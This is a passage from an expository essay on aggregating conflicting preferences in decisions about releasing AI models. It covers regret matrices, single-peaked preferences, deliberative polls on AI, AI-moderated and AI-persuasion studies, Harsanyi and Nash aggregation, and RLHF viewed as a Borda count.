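Schönwandt and colleagues replaced the three worldviews with 49 "value personas". They built each from four values that matter for the lake: wealth, novelty, conformity to rules and care for nature. A persona gives each value low, medium or high importance. Wealth and care for nature count as opposites, as do novelty and conformity, so a persona cannot rate both values in a pair high or both low. That leaves seven combinations for each pair, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

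They also replaced the choice between fixed and adaptive regulation with a sliding scale:

*m* = 0.5 + 0.25 × (*care for nature*) − 0.25 × (*novelty*)

Each value is −1, 0 or 1. A persona with *m* = 1 wants fixed regulation, one with *m* = 0 wants the adaptive rule, and the others get a weighted mixture. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte had found that even slight changes in values could make the lake model behave very differently (*Implementing societal values as drivers for performance indicators to improve resilience analysis*, 2022). The 2023 study found that personas differing only slightly could end up with quite different strategies.

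This is a warning to anyone who relies on three broad types, but some of the variation may come from the method. The team ran each search for 10,000 iterations, although its tests suggested that the searches would not all stabilise until around 80,000. When the team recreated the original three worldviews, its results differed significantly from Lempert and Turner's. For example, the egalitarian search produced a single strategy, where the original had produced a range. The team suggested that a different random starting point and different search software might explain the differences.

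One of its economic findings is also hard to interpret. Every persona that wanted purely fixed regulation had very poor economic output, and no persona that wanted purely adaptive regulation did. But the personas that wanted fixed regulation also believed in a low tipping point, because care for nature strongly influenced both settings. Their poor output may therefore be due more to their strict limit on pollution than to the form of regulation.

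Schönwandt and colleagues did not search for a strategy that would work for all 49 personas, and the best strategies they found differed widely from persona to persona. Adding personas also makes a compromise harder to find if strategies are judged by their largest regret, because each new column in the matrix can raise a strategy's largest regret but never lower it.

Somebody must also decide which beliefs are too far from the evidence to be worth modeling. Linnerooth-Bayer reports that Lempert and Turner left this to the facilitators. She favors respecting competing views within "red lines" set by science. For the lake, scientists can at least rule out some tipping points. A facilitator drawing such a line for AI forecasts would have less evidence, and the parties would probably see the decision as part of the dispute.

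### A fourth option for the company

For the running example, a simple version of the matrix records each party's largest regret for each option across the three futures. Regret is, as before, the gap between scores. For instance, the caution party's largest regret for Release is 60, because if the safeguards fail, Release scores 0 and Hold scores 60.

| Option | Growth | Caution | Dispersal | Largest regret |
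|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Stage | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold | 80 | 15 | 0 | 80 |

Stage has the smallest maximum, and its largest regret belongs to the dispersal party. An analyst looking for a new option could start with that party's objection to narrow access. Suppose the company therefore designs a fourth option, Shared, which stages the release but gives early access to public bodies and smaller rivals as well. The parties score it as follows:

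| Party | Gradual progress | Fast, safeguards hold | Fast, safeguards fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 58 | 68 | 48 | 58.0 |
| Caution | 65 | 60 | 45 | 56.7 |
| Dispersal | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45.0 |

The largest regrets for Shared are 22 for the growth party and 15 for each of the others, so its overall maximum is little more than half that of Stage. Shared also beats every other option by two votes to one, although the other three still form a cycle among themselves. The caution and dispersal parties prefer it to both Release and Stage, and the growth and caution parties prefer it to Hold.

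A Pareto search on the average scores would have kept all four options, so it would not have singled out Shared. Stage would have stayed in the set because the growth party slightly prefers it to Shared.

Lempert and Turner's version would give each party its own model of the world. Suppose the growth party is certain that progress will be fast and the safeguards will hold, the caution party is certain that the safeguards will fail, and the dispersal party is certain that progress will be gradual. The largest regrets are then 60 for Release, 30 for Stage, 80 for Hold and 22 for Shared, so Shared still does best.

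Release meets the joint threshold of 50 in two futures, but Shared meets it only if progress is gradual, because the dispersal party scores Shared at 45 if progress is fast and the safeguards hold. With a threshold of 40, Shared satisfies everyone in all three futures and wins. A company committed to the threshold of 50 would therefore have to reject an option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

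The majority for Shared is also fragile. The dispersal party prefers Shared to Release by less than two points on average. If that party put the chance of failing safeguards below about 27 percent, and split the remaining probability evenly between the other futures, it would prefer Release. Release would then beat Shared, Shared would beat Hold, and Hold would beat Release, so the company would face a cycle again.

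The result also depends on the caution party seeing public bodies' access as extra protection if the safeguards fail. If it instead thought that more users meant more leaks, and gave Shared 35 in the future where the safeguards fail, its average score for Shared would be 53.3. It would then prefer Stage, which would beat Shared by two votes to one. The company could not settle this through design alone, because it would need to know whether shared access is safer.

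The regret figures do not depend on probabilities but, like added scores, they depend on how much each party's points count. If the growth party's points counted half as much, Shared would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 15. If they counted more than about 1.8 times as much, Stage's maximum regret would be lower than Shared's.

### When a new option cannot help

Both the new rule for the lake and the Shared option rely on the parties caring about something besides their main conflict. Suppose instead that one party cares only about speeding up the spread of AI and another only about slowing it down, and that the available options give speeds from 20 to 80. At speed *s*, the first party's regret is 80 − *s* and the second's is *s* − 20, so the two always add up to 60.

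A new option at a speed of 50 would give each party a regret of 30, whereas either extreme gives one of them a regret of 60. A matrix would show this as a large improvement, even though, compared with any existing option, the new one helps one party by exactly as much as it hurts the other. The new option divides the loss equally, and whether that is fair is a separate question.

To get further, an analyst would need to find something else that at least one party values, such as who gets access, what safeguards come first, or a payment from one side to the other. The analyst could ask each party what it would still want to change if the speed were already fixed. If both truthfully answer "nothing", more searching will not produce an option that both prefer.

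Even then, the parties may be able to agree if their forecasts differ. Suppose the speed would otherwise be 50, and the company proposes to raise it to 80 if the safeguards pass a test and lower it to 20 if they fail. The party that wants a higher speed thinks a pass is 80 percent likely, so it expects an average speed of 68. The party that wants a lower speed thinks a pass is only 20 percent likely, so it expects an average of 32. Both prefer the proposal to a speed of 50, as long as they care only about the average. After the test, one of them will be 30 points worse off than if it had refused, and will have a strong reason to dispute the result.

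## The case for public deliberation

So far, the company in the running example has worked with the rankings the three parties brought to it. Supporters of deliberation think these rankings may change if people explain their reasons to one another before voting. A group that starts with a majority cycle might then end up with preferences that an ordinary vote can combine.

List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, defined deliberation as a procedure aimed at substantive, balanced and civil discussion, usually held before a collective decision. Optimists have hoped that rational discussion would lead to unanimity and make voting unnecessary, but List pointed out that very few organisations decide by consensus, and the Quakers are the usual example of one that does. Pessimists think opinions are too entrenched for a short discussion to change them usefully, but List thought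 experience contradicts this. He was more sympathetic to a third view, that people can come to agree on what they are disagreeing about even if they still disagree about the answer.

### Preferences that fit on a line

This kind of agreement matters because it can lead to single-peaked preferences, in which each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite point on a shared line. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have such preferences, one option beats every other by majority vote.

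The reason is that when people are sorted by where their favorites lie on the line, the middle person's favorite, M, beats every other option in a majority vote. In a vote between M and any option to its left, the middle person votes for M. So does everyone whose favorite is further right, because M lies between that option and their favorite. Together they form a majority, and the same argument works for options to the right. Removing M and repeating the process with the remaining options gives a full ranking without a cycle.

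Single-peaked preferences also remove the incentive to lie. Someone whose favorite is to the right of the middle position, M, can shift the middle only by claiming to want something to the left of M, which would give them a worse result.

The obvious line in the running example goes from Release through Stage to Hold. The growth party's ranking fits this line, with a peak at Release, and so does the caution party's, with a peak at Stage. The dispersal party's ranking doesn't fit, because it prefers both ends to the middle. No other order works either, because rankings fit a line of three options only if nobody ranks the middle one last, and each of these options is some party's last choice.

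Two parties with exactly opposite rankings can still place the options along the same line. If one ranks them Release, Stage, Hold and the other ranks them Hold, Stage, Release, both put Stage in the middle. Majority voting can therefore produce a winner even when direct opposition prevents a Pareto search from eliminating any option. But the winner may not be a compromise. If 51 of 101 people rank Release first and the other 50 rank Hold first, Release wins.

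### Learning or giving way

Suppose that, after discussion, the dispersal party comes to see the issue only as a question of caution and ranks Hold first, then Stage, then Release. Stage now beats Release with the votes of the caution and dispersal parties, and beats Hold with the votes of the growth and caution parties, so the cycle is gone and Stage wins.

Whether the dispersal party has learned something depends on why it changed its ranking, and the votes alone don't reveal the reason. Its average score for Stage was about 17 points below its score for Release. The company might have closed that gap by showing that the approved users would include public bodies and smaller rivals, in which case the party still cares about concentrated power but now expects less of it. Or everyone else may have talked about safety until the party's complaint seemed off the subject, and the party dropped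 a legitimate concern that nobody had answered.

Any of the three parties could change its ranking. For each possible middle option, the table shows which party's ranking does not fit the line and what happens if that party swaps its second and third choices.

| Option in the middle | Party that gives way | Its new ranking | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Dispersal | Hold, Stage, Release | Stage |
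| Release | Caution | Stage, Release, Hold | Release |
| Hold | Growth | Release, Hold, Stage | Hold |

In every row, the winning option is the one the conceding party originally liked least. Whoever chooses the topic of discussion can therefore have as much influence as a chair who sets the order of votes.

An organiser could check for this by asking the dispersal party, before and after the discussion, how much power it expects Stage to concentrate and how much it minds. If the first answer changes, the party has revised a belief that others can examine. If only the second changes, the party may have decided on reflection that it had exaggerated the worry, or it may have yielded to pressure.

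### How discussion could produce a shared line

Dryzek and List argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003) that deliberation and social choice theory support each other. The impossibility theorems help identify the conditions under which democratic decisions can be meaningful, and discussion can promote those conditions. Dryzek and List read the theorems as showing that democracy needs deliberation, rather than that democracy is impossible.

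List describes how this might happen in three steps:

1. People identify a common issue, such as a trade-off between the economy and the environment.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each person picks a favorite point and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of energy policy. People may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. Those who care most about the environment then rank wind first, gas second and coal third, while those who care most about cost use the reverse order.

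Computer models could help with the second step. Lempert describes decision making under deep uncertainty as "deliberation with analysis", and people can use a model to estimate roughly how fast or how safe each option would be. But the parties may disagree about the model, and then they may also disagree about how fast or safe the options are.

This is one of the main objections in Ottonelli and Porello's *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012). They argue that the three steps require people to share beliefs about the outcomes of every policy and to agree on a pair of opposed values. If productivity were the only accepted value, everyone would want the most productive option. Anyone who prefers a different option needs another value to appeal to, such as fairness, and everyone must accept that more of one value always means less of the other. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that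 this may be harder to achieve than agreement on the options themselves, and that it leaves little room for pluralism.

They also discuss an example from the economist Jonathan Aldred, in which someone prefers both very short and very long hair to medium-length hair. They suggest that this person is judging by something other than length, such as how cool the hair looks. The dispersal party similarly prefers both Hold and Release to Stage. A moderator who regarded caution as the agreed issue might think the party confused, but its ranking makes sense as a judgment about who holds power.

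These objections seem strong against the three steps, but discussion can end a cycle without those steps. List notes that a weaker condition, which Sen identified in 1966, is enough. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. Suppose the growth party becomes more worried about the safeguards and moves Stage to first place. Each option is still some party's last choice, so the rankings do not fit on a line. But nobody now ranks Release first, so Sen's condition holds and Stage wins. The cycle ends because one party changed its forecast, without any party adopting another's view of the issue.

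Large electorates may need to do little to prevent cycles. The risk of a cycle is highest when every ranking is equally common, but List reports that even slight departures from this balance can make the risk shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows. This is less reassuring for a company that consults three organised groups.

### What happened in deliberative polls

Most of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together, traditionally for a weekend. They talk in small moderated groups and question panels of experts who disagree with one another. The participants then answer the survey again.

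List and colleagues used nine of these polls, covering 13 issues on which participants had ranked three or more options. For each issue they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share it fitted. In the running example that share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties. The table shows the average results, grouped by how much public attention each issue had received.

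| Public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on Texas electricity policy, one on sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of Texas electricity policy | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across the 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 0.101, or about ten people in every hundred. The largest rise was on tax sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so the rise was not simply a result of participants coming to agree with one another. The share rose more among participants who knew more at the end (0.147) than among those who knew less (0.052), which suggests that learning played a part.

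The New Haven poll included an experiment that makes it more likely that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed tax sharing first. In both groups, support for tax sharing rose largely or entirely while that group was discussing it.

Deliberation produced no gain on the prominent issues, which is a serious limitation for disputes about AI. There, the better-informed participants moved towards a shared line by 0.081, but the less-informed moved away from one by 0.106. The release of powerful models now divides governments, companies and the public, so it may be more like a prominent issue such as the future of the monarchy than like local tax sharing.

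The polls are also weaker evidence about cycles than the averages suggest. On each of the 13 issues, one option beat or tied every other before the discussion began. Deliberation may have made a cycle less likely, but none of these groups started in the position of the company in the running example.

A change of mind among participants may not spread to the wider public. In the Australian poll, the share of participants whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 percent. Australian voters rejected that proposal in the 1999 referendum.

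### Pressure, bias and relapse

Discussion can also make a group's preferences worse. In computer simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences instead of eliminating them when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Representatives of organised parties, whose job is to defend a position, seem more likely to have this bias than a random sample of the public.

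Critics have also worried that groups drift to extremes or follow their most privileged members. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency toward either. This is reassuring for moderated discussions among randomly assigned people. List notes that researchers have found polarization mainly in groups whose members already think alike, such as a political party meeting on its own to decide its position.

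Deliberation even has an impossibility theorem of its own, which List proved in 2011. Suppose deliberation turns each set of rankings that people might start with into a set of rankings that they hold afterwards, and that it meets these conditions:

- It works for any starting rankings.
- Everyone ends with a consistent ranking.
- A group that starts unanimous stays that way.
- Nobody's final ranking always ignores the one they started with.
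- People's final views on a pair of options depend only on the group's earlier views on that pair.

With more than two options, the only process that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. List thinks the last condition is probably too strict, since hearing why others fear Hold might reasonably change someone's view of whether Release is better than Stage. But if this can happen, people may gain by misrepresenting their views during the discussion. The growth party, for example, might pretend to hate Stage to make Release look like the moderate choice.

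Even sincere changes may not last. Linnerooth-Bayer doubts that people keep their new opinions once they return to their usual surroundings, and List and colleagues cannot settle the question because they surveyed people only before and just after the events. Participants in a deliberative poll go home as private citizens, but a negotiator for the dispersal party would have to defend a new ranking to members who had missed the discussion.

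### Deliberative polls about AI

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several deliberative polls on AI with technology companies. Meta's first, in 2023, was about chatbots and involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The next was about AI agents. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) reports nearly 900 participants in five other countries and a control group of 1,033 people who only answered the surveys.

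In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The table gives some of the results as percentages of participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The remaining participants were neutral or had no opinion.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2 | 16.0 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
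| The user controls processing and capture | 72.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7 | 80.4 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6 | 38.9 | 48.8 | 46.4 |
| No rules on use in public | 35.8 | 24.3 | 47.9 | 64.5 |

Some of these are substantial changes of mind. Opposition to workplace and school rules, for instance, fell by more than half. But the apparent rise in support for government control mostly comes from people forming an opinion for the first time. The share with no opinion fell by about 7 points, and the average rating hardly changed. The lab reported each proposal separately, so the results don't show whether the participants' preferences moved closer to lying along a single line.

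The lab also asked participants in all three Meta forums whether AI had a positive effect on their lives. The share who thought so rose after deliberation in all ten national samples, by 1 to 12 points. People who had hardly used AI may have learned what it could do for them. They may also have responded to materials that focused on a product's uses, although an independent committee vetted the briefings on the glasses. A control group can show that an event changed opinions, but not whether it did so by informing people or by marketing to them. A caution party would want to know this before agreeing to a forum that an AI company sponsors.

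Opinion outside the forums changed at least as much as opinion inside them. In 2023, 49.8 percent of the American sample saw AI's effect on their lives as positive before deliberating, and 54.4 percent did afterwards. In 2025 the figures were 38.2 and 47.2 percent, so the 2025 group was less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group had been before. Companies that keep relying on old forum results may be following opinions the public no longer holds.

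Also in November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part. Participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

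In public, the companies mostly expressed general approval. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's focus. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but does not name any product or policy that the company changed as a result. More companies have joined for a 2026 forum.

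These forums also show how much depends on who sets the agenda. The industry forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them, which presuppose that companies will supply agents. The three proposals on what the glasses may capture ranged from constant recording to recording on command, and did not include glasses that cannot record. Organisers can ask outsiders to draw up the options. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for a poll on democratic reform. But this only moves the choice of agenda to different people. In the running example, a forum that discussed only how cautious to be would probably never hear the dispersal party's complaint.

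Even a carefully organised deliberation can lose many participants. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that, in a national deliberation, 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 were in the deliberating and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey after deliberating. If the people who stayed were unusually interested in AI, their conclusions may not represent the public's.

### Assemblies and international dialogues

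A citizens' assembly also gathers randomly chosen people, but they typically meet for longer and write joint recommendations. Belgium convened 60 residents over three weekends in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, to discuss AI in Europe. Assemblies suit questions that nobody has yet reduced to a list of options, so participants have more control over the agenda. But assemblies don't usually give members the same survey before and after, so it is hard to tell how far opinions moved. Members who still disagree at the end have to vote on the text, so an assembly needs an aggregation rule too.

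International projects have mostly collected opinions on a larger scale with less discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, developed a round of its Global Dialogues alongside the industry forum. The round explored how much people around the world would trust AI agents, according to the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts how the same group had earlier worked with Anthropic to have 1,000 people draft a constitution for AI. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, a more concrete use than any the sponsors of the 2025 forum have announced. But participants mainly voted on one another's proposals online, so the project is better evidence about aggregating opinions than about deliberation.

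### AI as moderator and as advocate

AI could make deliberation cheap enough to use often. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that each group might endorse, the members criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their views moved somewhat closer together.

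The system still had to aggregate preferences to choose among drafts. It predicted how each member would rank them and combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule. Like any other voting rule, this one must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the decision open. The growth, caution and dispersal parties could all agree that powerful models need good safeguards and fair access, and still disagree about whether to choose Release, Stage or Hold.

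In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, AI had a more limited role. Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants to talk, intervened when people were uncivil and moved the groups through the agenda. Participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5 percent did. Because participants chose whether to use the chatbot, comparing users with non-users could not show whether it influenced their opinions.

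That influence could be large if an AI system argued for one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. None of the 275 human persuaders tested was more persuasive than the average AI.

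The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. The systems wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. When limited to the length and speed of human replies, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Listeners were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. This is a problem for the idea that learning brings preferences into order, because people who absorb false claims may also feel they have learned a lot.

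Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations with a single advocate, whereas a deliberative poll exposes people to several sides. If every party had an equally good AI advocate, the advocates' effects might largely cancel out. But the researchers warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a dispute over whether to release a model, such a company would also be a party. Organisers could reduce the risk by limiting the speed and length of AI contributions and having people from all sides check the AI's claims.

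They could also wait before counting votes. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so opinions formed over a whole weekend may be more durable. But a deliberative poll takes its final survey at the end of the event, when any effect of one-sided persuasion would be close to its peak. A second survey some months later would show which changes had lasted.

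## The case for an explicit aggregation rule

The company will eventually release its model, stage it or hold it, whether or not the parties agree. Supporters of an explicit aggregation rule point out that any such choice favors some parties over others, and that outsiders can often work out which weights would justify it. Suppose the company picks Stage when it could have picked Shared, the version with early access for public bodies and smaller rivals. Summed over the three futures, Stage is worth 6 points more than Shared to the growth party, 5 less to the caution party and 55 less to the dispersal party. A weighted sum could favor Stage only if a point from the dispersal party counted for less than about a ninth of a point from the growth party. The company may never have considered that weighting, and might not want to defend it.

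*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training AI models on people's judgments. Developers already assign weights to people by deciding whom to recruit. Explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, but they also let other people see the consequences and object.

Not quite every decision contains hidden weights. Some balanced options would not be selected under any set of weights, as explained in the case for showing trade-offs, and a company may decide inconsistently from one model to the next. But that inconsistency is a reason to want a public rule. People who lose under a published rule can at least check that the company followed it.

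### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities instead of combining them in some other way. His aggregation theorem, which Mongin (1994) restates and extends, has three conditions:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
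- The collective ranking also follows expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the collective ranking places them level.

The third condition implies that the collective value of a prospect depends only on people's utilities. Call this value *f*(*u*), where *u* is the list of everyone's utilities. Now toss a fair coin between two prospects with utilities *u* and *v*. Each person's expected utility is halfway between the two, and by the second condition so is the collective value:

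*f*(½*u* + ½*v*) = ½*f*(*u*) + ½*f*(*v*)

The same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves like this:

*f*(*u*) = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*

The theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so it does not conflict with Arrow's theorem. Its second condition is the most disputable. If two hospitals want a single licence equally badly and their preferences have equal weight, the weighted sum is the same whether one of them is given the licence or they toss a coin for it, yet many people would think the coin toss fairer.

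The theorem also does not determine the weights. Harsanyi defended equal weights separately, by imagining an impartial person with an equal chance of having anyone's position and tastes. Such a person would want the highest average utility.

The table applies three sets of weights to the running example, with scores summed over the three futures.

| Weights | Release | Stage | Hold | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
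| All equal | 440 | 425 | 400 | 479 |
| Caution party counts double | 550 | 590 | 560 | 649 |
| Dispersal party counts triple | 700 | 585 | 740 | 749 |

Each of the three original options wins under one set of weights, and smaller changes to the weights could still matter. Stage overtakes Release once the caution party's weight passes about 1.27, and Hold overtakes it once the dispersal party's weight passes 2.

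Shared wins in every row. If the other two parties each have a weight of 1, Shared keeps winning until the growth party's weight exceeds 2.5 or the dispersal party's exceeds about 3.3. Increasing the caution party's weight never changes the result. The company could therefore test an option over many weights, as RDM tests it over many futures. Parties who would never agree on exact weights might still agree that the right ones lie within those limits.

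### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A sum makes sense only if everyone's points measure the same thing. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepted this and argued that people compare each other's satisfaction all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He thought they do this by estimating how a person's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and psychology. He considered these estimates meaningful, even though they may be wrong, especially across cultures.

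He acknowledged harder cases, such as judging how much other people enjoy abstract art that the observer does not, but thought that few political decisions depend on them. Disputes over AI may be an exception, because someone would have to compare the growth party's gain from earlier medical advances with the dispersal party's loss from living under concentrated power.

One workaround is to rescale each party's scores so that its best option gets 100 points and its worst gets 0. In the running example, Hold then wins with 191 points, against 185 for Stage and 156 for Release, although Hold came last when the company added the raw scores. The caution party's raw totals run only from 110 to 165, so rescaling stretches them much more than the growth party's, which run from 70 to 200. This method assumes that every party has the same amount at stake, which the growth party could reasonably deny.

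Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection, which Weymark (2005) discusses in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. Expected utilities describe how a person ranks gambles, and other numbers can represent the same ranking. The figures that Harsanyi's theorem adds up therefore need not measure how well off anyone is. The caution party's utilities would look the same whether it avoids gambles because it dislikes risk or because it expects to suffer more from a bad outcome. Weymark agreed that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not find the reply sufficient.

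The mathematics holds despite Sen's objection. A company that accepts the three conditions still has to use some weighted sum, but it cannot cite the theorem as proof that the sum measures total well-being.

### Bargaining and what happens if talks fail

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids comparing people's utilities. Let *d* be the utility that each party gets if talks fail. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than that, the parties choose the one with the highest product of gains:

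(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)

If the growth party halved its scores, every product would also halve and the same option would win. A product also favors options whose benefits are spread evenly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but with two people the first answer has a product of 4 and the second a product of 3.

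The drawback is that the result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. The table shows how each party's total would change if the parties agreed on Shared instead of accepting a given default.

| If talks fail | Growth | Caution | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −26 | +60 | +5 |
| Stage | −6 | +5 | +55 |
| Hold | +104 | +10 | −35 |

At least one party loses in every row. The same is true of any other pair of options, so at least one party will refuse to leave whichever option is the default.

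Replacing the default with a lottery between the options does not help in this example. If the default is Release, Shared or Hold, the party whose favorite it is would reject any lottery in its place. If the default is Stage, the growth party would accept a lottery between Shared and Release only if it gave at least three chances of Release for every ten of Shared, but the caution party would accept fewer than one.

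But a lottery can help if it is the default. Suppose the company will draw lots between Release, Stage and Hold if talks fail. The parties then expect totals of 150, 145 and about 127. Shared gives them 174, 170 and 135, so all three gain by agreeing to Shared. Real uncertainty could have the same effect, for instance if nobody knew what a government would impose. The parties must also roughly agree on the odds. If the dispersal party thought Hold had a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, it would expect 137.5, which is more than the 135 it gets from Shared, and would refuse.

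Compensation is another way to reach agreement. If the default is Stage, the growth party would prefer Shared if it also got something worth only a little more than 6 points in total, such as an earlier date for general release. The dispersal party would gain 55 points, so it could concede a lot in return. If the default is Hold, the other parties have to offer the dispersal party something worth more than 35 points. That may be difficult, because a group that fears corporate power may see a payment from the company as part of the problem.

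The parties can also link the decision to other issues. Osika and colleagues describe the dispute over Ethiopia's new dam on the Nile, which could hold back water that Egypt and Sudan need. The rules for releasing water from the basin's reservoirs also affect how much hydropower Egypt and Ethiopia generate, so the countries have more than one thing to trade. An AI company could similarly combine a release date with commitments on outside testing or prices for smaller rivals.

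### Voting rules inside model training

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that this process combines people's preferences opaquely, and that developers should choose the rule for combining them deliberately. They suggested, for example, that a jury could rank the possible answers and a stated rule could merge the rankings before training. The choice of rule can change the outcome. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

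Standard training turns out to resemble a rule from the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that it ranks answers by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back to the 1920s and give a short proof. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*) and predicts that *y* will beat another answer *z* with this probability:

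1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher *r*(*y*) always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers the same way Borda's method does.

Release, Stage and Hold tie under Borda's method, so a reward model trained on the three parties' comparisons would score them equally. If Shared were included, it would win six of its nine comparisons, and each of the other options would win four.

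The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. In practice, one formula has to score all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the best overall fit can then rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the broader point that every method of training on preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

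Comparisons also reveal little about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the resulting loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. They assumed that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people choose more consistently when they care more. A number *β* measures how consistent they are. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this level:

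(*β* / 2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

At *β* = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99 percent of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only about 39 percent of the achievable average. When *β* is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best method's. RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with *β* if the developer also requires the model to stay close to its original behavior, as developers usually do. These worst cases do not show how much today's models lose in practice.

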